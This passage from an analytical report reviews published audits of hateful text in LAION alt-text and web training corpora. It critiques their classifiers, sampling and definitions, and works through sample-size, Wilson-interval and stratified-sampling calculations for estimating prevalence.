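Birhane and colleagues use their results to warn against extrapolating from one dataset to another. If the upper limit for LAION-400M, 0.304%, also applied to LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset would contain about 7.1 million flagged rows. Their sample from LAION-2B-en puts the number at no less than 7.9 million. (They give the upper end as 8.6 million, apparently by mistake, because 0.347% of 2.32 billion is about 8.05 million.)

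Birhane and colleagues argue that the usual confidence intervals may fail because pages in Common Crawl link to one another, so rows taken from them are not independent. This reasoning seems mistaken. An interval for the share of flagged rows in a fixed list only requires selecting rows from the list at random, which they did. The relationships between the pages behind those rows don't matter.

The extrapolation failed because LAION-400M is not a random sample of LAION-2B-en. An interval estimated for one dataset does not apply to the other, however large the sample, so each version needs its own sample.

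### Flagged captions on "safe" images

To find out whether filtering by LAION's image safety tag would also remove hateful text, Birhane and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in their sample of LAION-2B-en. (LAION-400M has three broad categories in place of numerical image scores, so they left it out.) Captions were distributed like this:

| Hatefulness score of the caption | Images tagged unsafe (0.5 or above) | Images tagged safe (below 0.5) |
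|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 91.44% | 99.57% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2.31% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.40% | 0.12% |
| Above 0.75 | 3.85% | 0.12% |

Pysentimiento flagged 6.25% of the captions on unsafe images, compared with 0.24% on safe ones, so an unsafe image was about 26 times as likely to have a flagged caption. The correlation between image and caption scores was still weak (0.227), because most captions on unsafe images also scored low.

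Birhane and colleagues describe the hateful text that remains after filtering as "trace amounts". The phrase fits its share of all captions, but most of the flagged text remains. Removing every image tagged unsafe would lower the HCR only from 0.344% to 0.24%, a reduction of about 30%. More than 5 million flagged captions would remain in LAION-2B-en. The researchers read some of these and found captions about sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures.

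They therefore recommend filtering by text and image together, and want dataset creators to publish raw scores from several detectors. Someone training a model to illustrate children's stories could then choose a stricter threshold than someone training one to generate stock photos.

### The limits of the audit

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources to analyse only a sample, and that they know of no research on how pysentimiento performs across varieties of English or on particular topics. The use of a sample is a minor concern because their sampling error is already tiny, but the uncertainty about pysentimiento's performance is serious. They cite evidence that other classifiers flag tweets in African-American English as abusive far more often, and they ask other researchers to repeat the audit with different detectors.

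Neither paper reports checking a sample of flagged captions to see how many were hateful. Birhane and colleagues picked two captions at random as examples, and reviewers working from a written policy might decide that neither is hate speech. One, which scored 0.902 for hatefulness, is a hostile political claim that President Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroy American jobs. The other, which scored 0.967, is a pornographic caption about sexual role play between a "slave" and a "mistress".

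### The 2025 rerun

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) applies the same classifier to a much larger share of the data. It covers the 375.7 million image-text pairs, about 91% of LAION-400M, whose images were still online in September 2022. The paper's main aim is to label the people in the images. An appendix uses these labels to calculate HCR separately for images that show only women and images that show only men.

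At every threshold, the hatefulness, targeting and aggression scores were all higher for images of women. As in the 2023 audit, many more captions scored high for hatefulness than for targeting or aggression.

Girrbach and colleagues write that their results agree with the earlier ones, but the agreement concerns the general pattern. They plot the rates as curves without stating the values, and give no overall HCR to compare with 0.298%. Only 107.5 million of the images contain a recognisable person, so the curves cover less than a third of the dataset. Even a matching figure would have been weak confirmation, because the same classifier would make the same mistakes. The rerun also does not include LAION-2B-en, so it cannot be used to test the 15% difference.

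Pysentimiento's hate model concentrates on hatred of women and immigrants, which Girrbach and colleagues think explains why images of women got higher hate scores than images of men. But when they measured the tone of the captions with a sentiment tool, 21% of those on images of women were negative, compared with 33% for men.

Sexual content probably explains part of the gap. Girrbach and colleagues observe that "a large portion" of the high hatefulness scores comes from NSFW text, but they do not say how large. The share can be roughly estimated from the 2023 figures for LAION-2B-en. If 2.9% of images are unsafe, as LAION reported for the whole dataset, about half of the captions that score above 0.75 accompany unsafe images. The audit's rates imply that only about 1.7% of the sampled images were unsafe, which would lower that share to just over a third. Neither figure measures the sexual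 content of the text itself, since a pornographic caption can accompany a harmless picture. But a good part of the HCR probably comes from pornography, some of it degrading enough to count as hate and some of it not.

### Effects on models

Both teams also studied models trained on the data. Birhane and colleagues took two CLIP-type models with the same architecture, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B-en, and had them match each of 597 portraits to one of eight labels, including "human being", "gorilla" and "criminal". The model trained on the larger dataset, LAION-2B-en, labeled 9.4% of the portraits "human being", compared with 18.6% for the other model. It labeled 77.4% of the Black men "criminal", compared with 14.0% for the other model, and 41.3% of the Black women, compared with 21.2%.

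Birhane and colleagues warn that such models are brittle and that different labels or a different architecture could reverse the result. According to Girrbach and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up study by Birhane's team found that some smaller models were less likely to make the "criminal" error when trained on the larger dataset. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of hateful captions, because the two training sets differ in other ways.

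Girrbach and colleagues provide better evidence that captions shape models, though only for gender stereotypes. They took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and measured how often each appeared with images of women and how strongly CLIP associated it with women. The first measure predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending on which portraits they used for the test. Nobody seems to have done the same for hateful text.

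### Other detectors

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports higher rates for LAION-2B-en. The paper's toxicity classifier flags 1.09% of the texts, about three times pysentimiento's rate, and a second method based on a taxonomy of offensive language flags 0.89%. Toxicity is a broader category than hate, so the figures do not conflict, but neither can be used as an estimate of the other.

The same source covers nine other collections of text. LAION-2B-en has the lowest share of flagged documents of the ten. The share is 5.75% for C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and 16.47% for OpenWebText, a collection of pages shared on Reddit. However, a web page has many more chances to contain an offensive sentence than a 67-character caption.

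The ranking reverses when the counts are divided by the amount of text. LAION-2B-en has about 91 offensive references to minorities per million tokens (words or parts of words), nearly five times as many as any other collection. It also has the highest rate of harmless references to minorities, about 6,140 per million tokens, which is 3.5 times the next highest rate. A detector that reacts to the mere mention of a group would therefore produce many false alarms on alt-text.

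*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) is a smaller audit of the image-text pairs used to train LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. It reports that a classifier called Toxic-BERT flagged 892 captions with more than 80% confidence, and that other models flagged 7,111 images as unsafe. The researchers removed 7,531 pairs in total, which implies that 472 pairs were flagged for both caption and image. If so, an image filter alone would again have missed many of the flagged captions, in this case nearly half.

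### Audits of web text

Researchers have audited ordinary web text for longer. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a random 1% of the files in a late-2020 release of Common Crawl and kept 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They compared three hate-speech detectors:

- DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24% of pages.
- HateSonar, an older statistical classifier, flagged 4.02%.
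- A word list flagged 6.38%, counting only pages with at least three matches. With one match the rate would have been 17.78%, and with ten it would have been 1.16%.

The three detectors produced similar totals but flagged different kinds of content. Luccioni and Viviano read some of the flagged pages and found that the word list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. Because detectors can produce similar rates while flagging different pages, the fact that all three gave a rate of about 5% is weak evidence that this rate is right.

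A more recent audit found a far lower rate. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb. They separated "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, such as news reports about a riot, which discuss it. Toxic pages on hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of each filtered collection. Topical pages on the same subjects were 6 to 12 times as common.

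The drop from about 5% to 0.2% probably comes mostly from differences in the detectors and in what each team counted as hate, though the crawls were also from different years. Sampling error cannot explain it, because both teams examined at least a million Common Crawl pages. The difference between the two LAION datasets is small by comparison, so changing the detector can shift the measured rate far more than changing the dataset version.

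Both audits found that common quality filters do little to remove hateful text. Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three groups by how closely the language resembled high-quality text. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 0.42% of the best group and 3.11% of the worst, but DELIMIT flagged almost the same share of each, 5.77% of the best and 5.66% of the worst.

Mendu and colleagues also measured GPT-4o's errors. Two experts labeled 491 pages, including 43 with toxic hate or violence. GPT-4o found 61% of those 43, and 73% of the pages it put in this category belonged there. Many of the errors involved pages that merely reported on hateful statements. Because the sample included only 43 toxic pages, the true share that GPT-4o finds could be from about 46% to 74%. The sample also had a far higher proportion of harmful material than the web does, so the 73% may not hold for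 ordinary pages. The published rates of 0.2% and 0.3% are not corrected for these errors.

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched for extremist text in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection used to train the OLMo language models. Four language models labeled the sample, and GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document they had flagged. Using three definitions of extremism combined, the four models each flagged between 390 and 1,262 documents. After the recheck, between 217 and 280 remained, or 0.11% to 0.14% of the sample. The recheck removed most of the disagreement between the models, though partly because GPT-4o mini made all the final decisions.

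Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed documents. She classified 10 as extremist and 6 as hate speech without extremist narratives. The other 14 included news articles, partisan rants and texts with too little context to judge. Because she read so few, the share of all confirmed documents that were extremist or hateful could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

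The true rate could be higher or lower than the one Nikolaev and Mattheis published. They call their estimate a lower bound because they did not look for extremist documents that the models had missed. But wrongly flagged documents could make the estimate too high, and nearly half of the flagged documents Mattheis read were neither extremist nor hateful. If the same were true of all 217 documents in the smallest set, the rate would be about 0.06%.

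They also argue that reading a small random sample of the unflagged documents would not have helped much. They have a point, because if someone read 1,000 of these documents and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, more than twice the published estimate. YouTube has the same problem with its lowest-risk stratum and deals with it by labeling far more items.

### Human checks

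The audits differ most in whether people checked the hate labels:

| Audit | Material | Human check of hate labels | Errors it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | LAION alt-text | None reported | None |
| Girrbach and colleagues | LAION-400M alt-text | None reported (two people checked gender and race labels on 648 images) | None |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl pages | Informal reading of flagged pages | None in numbers |
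| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb pages | Two experts labeled 491 selected pages | False alarms and misses |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | Dolma documents | One expert read 30 confirmed documents | False alarms only |

No published audit appears to have used the full platform method on alt-text, with a random sample, trusted labels under a written definition, and an interval that covers both sampling and labeling errors. LAION came fairly close when it counted 3,456 samples by hand, but it checked images rather than alt-text. Birhane and colleagues have already sampled and scored 16 million captions, which are public. Nobody has yet labeled a random subset of them by hand, including captions that pysentimiento did not flag.

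## Drawing the sample from a dataset of billions of rows

Platforms measure prevalence as a share of views, but a training dataset has no viewers, so an auditor first has to decide what to count instead. The main options are the dataset's rows, the distinct texts in those rows, and training exposures, which count an alt-text each time a model processes it in training. The same dataset can have a different rate for each.

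### Rows, distinct texts and training exposures

An invented example shows how far apart the rates can be. A dataset has a million rows with a million different alt-texts, and 1,000 of them are hateful. Then someone adds 1,000 rows that all have the same new hateful caption:

| What the rate counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Distinct texts | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Training exposures, if the model processes every row once | 0.10% | 0.20% |
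| Training exposures, if the developer first removes repeated texts | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Training exposures, if the developer uses the new rows five times each | 0.10% | 0.46% |

The number of hateful rows doubles, but the number of distinct hateful texts rises only from 1,000 to 1,001. In the last line, the developer favors large pictures by training on those rows five times and on the rest once. A tenth of the original rows, hateful and harmless alike, have large pictures. All the new rows do, so they add 5,000 hateful exposures to the original 1,400.

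The exposure rate has the same form as Pinterest's formula for views. If E is the number of times a training run uses a row's alt-text, and Y is 1 for hateful alt-text and 0 for harmless alt-text, the rate is ΣEY / ΣE. E is 0 for any row the developer filters out.

*What's In My Big Data?* found that 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion rows in LAION-2B-en (54%) have exactly the same text as at least one other row. These rows contain 342 million different texts, so the whole dataset has about 1.41 billion distinct texts. The most common one, "Front Cover", appears about a million times.

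In a dataset this large, a single caption with 1,000 copies would hardly change the hateful share of rows. If 0.3% of rows were hateful, there would be about 7 million of them. The share depends more on whether hateful texts repeat more often than harmless ones. The average text in LAION-2B-en appears 1.6 times. If the average hateful text appeared three times, the hateful share of rows would be almost double the hateful share of distinct texts. The published audits do not appear to report how often flagged captions repeat.

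In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) estimate that roughly 700 million images, about a third of the dataset, are duplicates. They compressed the images' CLIP embeddings and searched for near-identical neighbours with three methods, which found between 625 and 682 million duplicates. When they checked a sample against the uncompressed embeddings, about 91% of the matches held up. They also expect to have missed some duplicates.

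This figure is a poor guide to how many texts are repeated. Fifty websites can publish the same photograph with fifty different captions, and the caption "Front Cover" can accompany pictures of many different books. Removing duplicate images also removes their captions. Webster and colleagues' procedure keeps the first copy it reaches, so the order of the files may decide whether a hateful caption or a harmless one for the same picture remains.

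Developers do remove duplicates. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was de-duplicated before training. Other filters can remove much more. Merchant and colleagues started from the roughly 2.1 billion English rows of Re-LAION's research-safe version. Size and shape requirements left 39 million rows, and quality filters left 19 million, less than 1% of the original number. They then replaced every caption, so the exposure rate for the original alt-text is undefined in their training runs.

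Training exposures are the closest equivalent of a platform's views, because a caption can only affect a model that processes it. But an exposure rate describes one training run rather than a dataset, and calculating it requires a record of which rows the developer used and how often, which developers rarely publish. A rate for rows is better for a public audit because anyone with the metadata files can calculate and check it. The rate for distinct texts is mainly useful for learning how varied the hateful material is, for example to build a filter.

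An auditor can also estimate the other two rates from a random sample of rows. For exposures, each sampled row has weight E. For distinct texts, each has weight 1/m, where m is the number of rows in the dataset with the same text, because a text with m copies is m times as likely to be sampled. A random sample of the whole dataset works badly when a developer used only a small part of it. In a sample of 20,000 rows, only about 180 would belong to the 19 million that Merchant and colleagues kept, so an auditor would do better to sample those rows directly.

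### The sampling frame

The metadata files are the obvious sampling frame for a sample of rows. The auditor can number all the rows and have a computer pick some at random. If the auditor publishes the program and its starting value, others can draw the same sample. Taking the same number of rows from each file, as Birhane and colleagues did, gives every row an equal chance of selection only if the files are equally long. If they aren't, the auditor needs to weight each file's result in proportion to the file's length.

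A tempting alternative is to sample only rows whose images are still online, but that frame shrinks every year:

- Girrbach and colleagues recovered about 91% of LAION-400M in September 2022.
- *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), a paper on how to tell whether a model trained on a given image, reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it tried were dead.
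- Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, tried 12.8 million random links from DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion pairs that also comes from Common Crawl. In April 2025, 21.4% failed, although all of them had worked two years earlier.
- Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, had tried 372 million DataComp links by April 2026, and 23.9% had failed.

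These figures come from different datasets and download programs, so they do not give an exact rate of decay. Some failed links are also still live. The server refused access in 19% of the failures that Hong and colleagues recorded, and some of those images still opened in an ordinary browser.

The losses are also not random. More than half of the failed links in CommonPool pointed to websites from which no image in the sample would download. Links whose captions mentioned invoices, credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average, while those that mentioned résumés failed much less often. Hong and colleagues did not test links with hateful captions, but their failure rate could easily differ too, for example if hosting companies close hateful sites.

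An auditor who sampled only working links could mistake their rate of hateful captions for the rate in the whole dataset. Suppose that 0.3% of all rows are hateful and a fifth of all links are dead. The rate among working links would be 0.23% if 40% of the links with hateful captions were dead, and 0.34% if 10% of them were.

The metadata files keep the caption after the image has gone, so dead links only matter if the labeler needs to see the picture. In that case the auditor should keep the rows with missing pictures in the sample and report how many there are. Replacing them with fresh draws would limit the sample to rows with working links. A working link may also lead to the wrong picture, since the website's owner may have put a different one at the same address.

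Access to the metadata also limits sampling. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, it asked users to delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. Researchers starting a new audit therefore have to use Re-LAION-5B and state which version they sampled, because the English part has about 2.16 billion rows in the research version and 2.1 billion in research-safe. For the original LAION-2B-en, the 12.8 million captions that Birhane and colleagues drew in 2023 are still public. Labeling a random subset of these captions would still give a valid estimate for the withdrawn dataset, because a random subset of a random sample is also a random sample.

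The LAION audits cover only English rows, and their rates can't be extended to the rest of the dataset. English rows make up only 39% of the research version of Re-LAION, which also has 2.13 billion rows in other languages and 1.23 billion without an identified language, according to LAION. An auditor who wanted a rate for all of Re-LAION would treat the three parts as strata and weight their results by 39% for English, 39% for other languages and 22% for unidentified languages.

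The division is imperfect because the software often has only a few words to analyze. One of the heavily duplicated images that Webster and colleagues found in LAION-2B-en has the German caption "Rambo 5 und Rocky Spin-Off - Sylvester Stallone gibt Updates". Such rows belong to the population even if the labeler cannot read them, so they need a translation or a second labeler. Dropping them would change the population, and counting them all as harmless could make the estimated rate too low.

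### How many labels

The confidence interval for a simple random sample also gives the necessary sample size. For an expected rate p and a margin of error d, a 95% interval requires

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

At a rate of 0.3%, a margin of a tenth of the rate is 0.03 percentage points. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.003 × 0.997 / 0.0003², or about 128,000 labels. At 15 seconds per caption, labeling would take more than 530 hours. Doubling the margin to a fifth of the rate cuts the number of labels to about 32,000.

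Rarer content takes more labels to measure with the same relative precision. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that a margin of error of a tenth of the rate takes about 384,000 labels at a prevalence of 0.1%, but fewer than 3,500 at 10%. In each case the sample has to contain roughly the same number of positive items, somewhat under 400, because the relative precision of a rare rate depends almost entirely on how many hateful captions are in the sample.

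The auditor has to guess the rate to use the formula, since nobody knows the true rate in advance. If the auditor plans for 0.3% and the true rate is 0.1%, the 128,000 labels will include about 128 hateful captions instead of 384, and the margin of error will be about 17% of the rate instead of 10%.

When a sample contains only a few hateful captions, the textbook interval breaks down. With 3 in 1,000, it runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, and a negative rate is impossible. The textbook formula goes wrong because it uses the observed rate to calculate how much chance variation to expect. The Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, calculates the variation separately for each possible true rate. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ satisfies

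|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 hateful captions in 1,000, the Wilson interval is 0.10% to 0.88%. It is asymmetrical around 0.3% because three hits are quite likely at a true rate of 0.6% but impossible at a rate of zero. With several hundred hits, the Wilson interval is almost the same as a symmetrical one.

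If the sample contains no hateful captions at all, the textbook interval shrinks to exactly zero, which is plainly wrong. A better upper limit is the true rate at which an empty sample would still occur one time in twenty. The chance of drawing n harmless rows in succession is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of almost exactly 3/n. After 1,000 harmless captions the true rate could be up to 0.3%, and after 20,000 it could be up to 0.015%. (The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.8/n, because it allows for error on both sides.)

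By this rule, a general sample can reveal little about small groups. If an auditor divided 20,000 labels equally among 100 languages, each would get 200. A language with no hateful captions in its sample could still have a rate of up to 1.5%, five times the 0.3% in the examples above.

### Using classifier scores to choose the rows

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. As on YouTube, the classifier's scores affect only how heavily each group is sampled, so a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

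Suppose an auditor can afford 20,000 labels and divides the rows into three groups by their pysentimiento scores. The sizes of the groups roughly match the scores from the 2023 audit, but the hateful rates are invented:

| Score | Share of rows | Assumed hateful rate | Labels | Hateful captions expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 0.5) | 0.34% | 50% | 1,370 | 685 |
| Middle (0.25 to 0.5) | 0.30% | 10% | 725 | 73 |
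| Low (below 0.25) | 99.36% | 0.05% | 17,905 | 9 |
| Total | 100% | 0.25% | 20,000 | 767 |

Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, sets how many labels each group gets. It makes the standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) as small as possible for a given total number of labels. Each group gets labels in proportion to W × σ, where W is its share of all rows and σ = √(p(1 − p)) measures how much its rows differ from one another, with p the fraction of its captions that are hateful. If all the captions in a group were hateful, or all were harmless, σ would be 0 and one label would be enough. σ is highest, at 0.5, when half are hateful.

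Here W × σ is 0.0017 for the high-score group, 0.0009 for the middle and 0.0222 for the low. The low-score group therefore gets 0.0222/0.0248 of the labels, or about 90%, even though only about nine of its labelled captions are likely to be hateful. It gets this share because it has 292 times as many rows as the high-score group, which more than offsets the high-score group's more informative labels (σ is 22 times as large there). The low-score group also contains a fifth of all the hateful captions in this example, which in a dataset of 2.16 billion rows would be about 1.1 million captions that the classifier scores as safe.

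The high-score group still gets far more than its share. The auditor would label about one row in 5,400 there, compared with one in 120,000 in the low-score group. Other ways of dividing the 20,000 labels do worse:

| Design | High | Middle | Low | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 68 | about 60 | about 19,872 | 0.035 |
| Strata in proportion to size | 68 | 60 | 19,872 | 0.028 |
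| Equal numbers | 6,667 | 6,667 | 6,667 | 0.027 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,370 | 725 | 17,905 | 0.018 |

With Neyman allocation, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.034 points, or 14% of the true rate of 0.25%. A simple random sample would need about 81,000 labels for the same margin. This reduction in labels is larger than in Barnett's YouTube example, mainly because the assumed classifier puts 80% of the hateful captions into less than 1% of the rows.

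The saving depends heavily on how many hateful captions the classifier misses. If the hateful rate in the low-score group were 0.2% instead of 0.05%, that group would contain half of the hateful captions. The same allocation would have a standard error of 0.034 percentage points, compared with 0.045 for a simple random sample, so 20,000 stratified labels would give only as much precision as about 35,000 random ones.

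Even when the assumptions are right, the low-score group is the main source of uncertainty. If the auditor finds 9 hateful captions among the group's 17,905 labeled captions, the Wilson interval for the group's rate of hateful captions runs from 0.026% to 0.096%. If the auditor labeled only the flagged captions, this uncertainty would still exist, but the reported interval would not show it.

The auditor can score a large random sample instead of billions of rows, divide the sample into groups, and label some rows from each. The group sizes are then estimates too, but estimating them from the 12.8 million captions scored in the 2023 audit would add only about 0.2% to the variance in the example.

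LAION's own columns can be used without computing new scores, but they help less. In the 2023 audit, captions on images tagged unsafe were 26 times as likely to be flagged as captions on other images. If the flagged captions were the hateful ones, dividing the rows by this tag alone would reduce the number of labels needed by only about a fifth, because about 70% of the flagged captions accompany images tagged safe.

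### Tests on moderated comments

Wei and colleagues tested designs of this kind on a closely related problem, estimating how much harmful content a moderation system misses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the term. Wei and colleagues argue that the literal meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare. They recommend reporting precision and recall (also called sensitivity).

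Wei and colleagues' main test uses CivilComments, a collection of about 1.7 million comments from news sites. At least ten people rated each comment, and 5.9% count as toxic because at least half of their raters called them toxic. Wei and colleagues built a simple filter that removes any comment containing one of ten keywords. The filter is right about 95% of the time, yet it removes only 33% of the toxic comments.

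Precision is easy to estimate because a moderator only needs to check a sample of the comments the filter removed. Estimating sensitivity also requires estimating how many toxic comments the filter missed. In this case, 4.1% of the remaining comments are toxic. Measuring that rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,250 labels, by the formula for simple random samples, and puts the filter's sensitivity between 28.9% and 37.9%.

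To reduce that number, Wei and colleagues trained a second classifier, used its scores to divide the remaining comments into groups, and simulated the labeling by revealing the existing ratings. The best design needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved none. They recommend groups of equal size and a small pilot sample from each group to estimate σ, which Neyman allocation requires but which is unknown beforehand. More groups can help, but with too many, the pilot samples use up labels that would be more useful elsewhere.

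They then tried the method on real comments from six Reddit forums, counting personal attacks as violations. For each forum they labeled 400 comments, 50 from each of eight groups. The estimated share of visible comments that were attacks ranged from 1.5% in r/legaladvice to 7% in r/politics. They calculated that stratified sampling would reduce the number of labels by 15% to 42%, depending on the forum. The classifier had been trained on a different forum, which is encouraging for alt-text, since pysentimiento was not built for that kind of text either.

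Wei and colleagues also estimated that moderators removed about 10% of the personal attacks in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers did not have the removed comments and assumed that all of them were personal attacks.

The confidence intervals in the Reddit study can't be right. For r/legaladvice, Wei and colleagues report a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75% from 400 labels, a margin of about a sixth of the rate. But the same table lists 5,027 as the number of stratified labels needed for a wider margin, a fifth of the rate. An estimate of 1.5% corresponds to 6 attacks in 400 comments, for which the Wilson interval is 0.7% to 3.2%, and stratification would narrow that only modestly. The savings of 15% to 42% are also rough because they come from these small samples. The CivilComments result is stronger evidence because every comment already had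 a label, so the researchers could repeat the sampling many times.

Some of their advice also needs adjusting for alt-text, where hateful content is probably much rarer and a small group at the top of the scale works better than eight groups of equal size. With equal groups, the top one would contain 12.5% of all rows, mixing the few high-scoring rows with many more harmless ones. In the 20,000-label example, only about 1.6% of the captions in that group would be hateful, and the standard error would be 0.025 points instead of 0.018.

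A pilot of 50 captions from the low-score group would almost always contain no hateful ones, so the estimated σ would be 0 and the group would get no further labels. Wei and colleagues prevent this by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative label to each pilot. The assumed rate in the low-score group then becomes 1 in 52, nearly 40 times the true rate in the example, and the group gets about 98% of the labels instead of 90%. If the pilots for the other two groups were accurate, this would raise the standard error only from 0.018 to 0.021 points. Giving the low-score group too few labels would raise it much more.

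## Deciding which alt-text is hateful

The definition of "hateful" can change a measured rate more than any choice of sampling method. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted random samples of tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. "Offensive" meant insults or swearing that did not attack anyone's identity. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, so counting both as hateful would have made the rate 3.5 to 20 times as high.

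The measured rate also depends on which groups the definition protects. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups as hate, including a German tweet that called the Greens vermin. Such attacks made up 66% of the hate in their German sample. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy does not list political affiliation, so under Meta's list the German rate would fall from 1.0% to roughly 0.3%. Both definitions are reasonable, but readers cannot tell from the rate alone which one the labelers used.

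### Platform rules and pysentimiento's training data

Meta's current policy covers direct attacks on people, but not on concepts or institutions, and lists ten protected characteristics, such as race and religion. It also protects migrants and refugees from the most severe attacks. The United Nations' broader definition includes "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are, and its list of characteristics is open-ended. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this definition to choose datasets for a survey.

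An audit that uses a platform's policy should specify the version, because Meta alone lists at least 25 versions of its hate speech policy dated between May 2018 and February 2024.

The Hate Content Rate depends on labels that pysentimiento learned to reproduce, with no written policy behind it. According to the model's description page, pysentimiento's *Hate Speech detection in English*, the developers took a language model trained on English tweets and trained it further on data from SemEval 2019 Task 5, a research competition. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) describe its English data in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* as 13,000 tweets, half about women and half about immigrants. They found tweets by monitoring likely victims, downloading the histories of known haters and searching for keywords such as "migrant", "refugee" and common insults for women.

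Labelers marked a tweet as hateful only if it attacked women or immigrants. The model therefore had little chance to learn to recognize antisemitic or homophobic captions, and may miss many of them.

Only about 10% of the tweets that Basile and colleagues labeled were hateful, but they raised the share to about 42% in the data they released. A model trained on this mixture will tend to give scores that are too high for a dataset where hate is rare. If the scores were accurate probabilities for the competition's tweets, and LAION differed only in that 0.3% of its captions were hateful, a caption with a score of 0.5 would have about a 0.4% chance of being hateful, and one with a score of 0.98 about 17%.

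In the competition, a "targeted" tweet was a hateful one aimed at an individual, and hate against a whole group counted as untargeted. Birhane and colleagues instead describe the "targeted" score as showing whether a text is aimed at a specific group, such as women or immigrants. The competition's definition explains why the caption about Biden's spending and illegal immigrants scored high for hatefulness but only 0.024 for targeting.

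The "aggressive" label records whether the author of a hateful tweet is aggressive or incites violence. A tweet can be hateful without getting this label, for example if it mocks women with a stereotype about making sandwiches.

Labelers judged targeting and aggression only for tweets they had already marked as hateful, so neither score should be higher than the hatefulness score. But the T-shirt slogan in the LAION audit scored higher for targeting than for hatefulness, and the joke about burning a man's trousers scored higher for aggression (0.517). The "any-of-the-three" rate counts both captions at a threshold of 0.5, so an audit of hateful text should use the hatefulness score alone.

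### Hard cases in alt-text

Four captions published by Birhane and colleagues show how much the label "hateful" depends on the rule used. The narrow rule, like Meta's, requires a direct attack on people because of a protected characteristic. The broad rule follows the UN definition of hate speech. The labels reflect one reading of each rule, and other readers might label the captions differently.

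| Caption, paraphrased | Hatefulness score | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants while taxes destroy American jobs | 0.902 | Not hateful: attacks a policy | Hateful: presents immigrants as undeserving |
| T-shirt slogan telling the reader to shut up and be like Nancy | 0.395 | Not hateful | Not hateful |
| A bored, rich blonde shoplifter has rough sex | 0.934 | Not hateful: no attack on women as a group | Uncertain: may demean her as a woman |
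| A "slave" tied to a tree is beaten in a sexual scene | 0.983 | Not hateful: describes a sexual scene | Hateful: presents violence against a woman as arousing |

At a threshold of 0.5, pysentimiento flags three of these captions. Under the narrow rule, none of the three is hateful. Under the broad rule, two are hateful and one is uncertain. Four examples are too few to establish pysentimiento's precision, but they show that its precision depends on the definition of hateful.

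Pornographic captions need their own rule because they probably make up much of what pysentimiento flags. This may be because the competition's data includes a sexual proposition sent to another user as an example of hate against an individual. On Twitter, such a message harasses the person who receives it, but similar words in a caption may only describe a film. The rule could count sexual captions as hateful if they degrade people for their sex or race, and exclude those that are only explicit.

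News headlines and book titles often mention hate without expressing it. Tonneau and colleagues found this problem in tweets that detectors ranked near the top, including a harmless one that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". A headline should usually count as harmless if it reports a racist remark, but not if it makes the racist claim itself. Product titles can be harmless, as when a history book has a slur in its title, or hateful, as when a shop sells a T-shirt whose slogan attacks a minority.

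Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisements ban slurs in any context, while its rules for ordinary posts allow them in some. The caption of the history book would break the advertising rule but might be acceptable in a post. The advertising rule is easier to apply consistently in a dataset audit, but the rule for posts is closer to what most people mean by hate.

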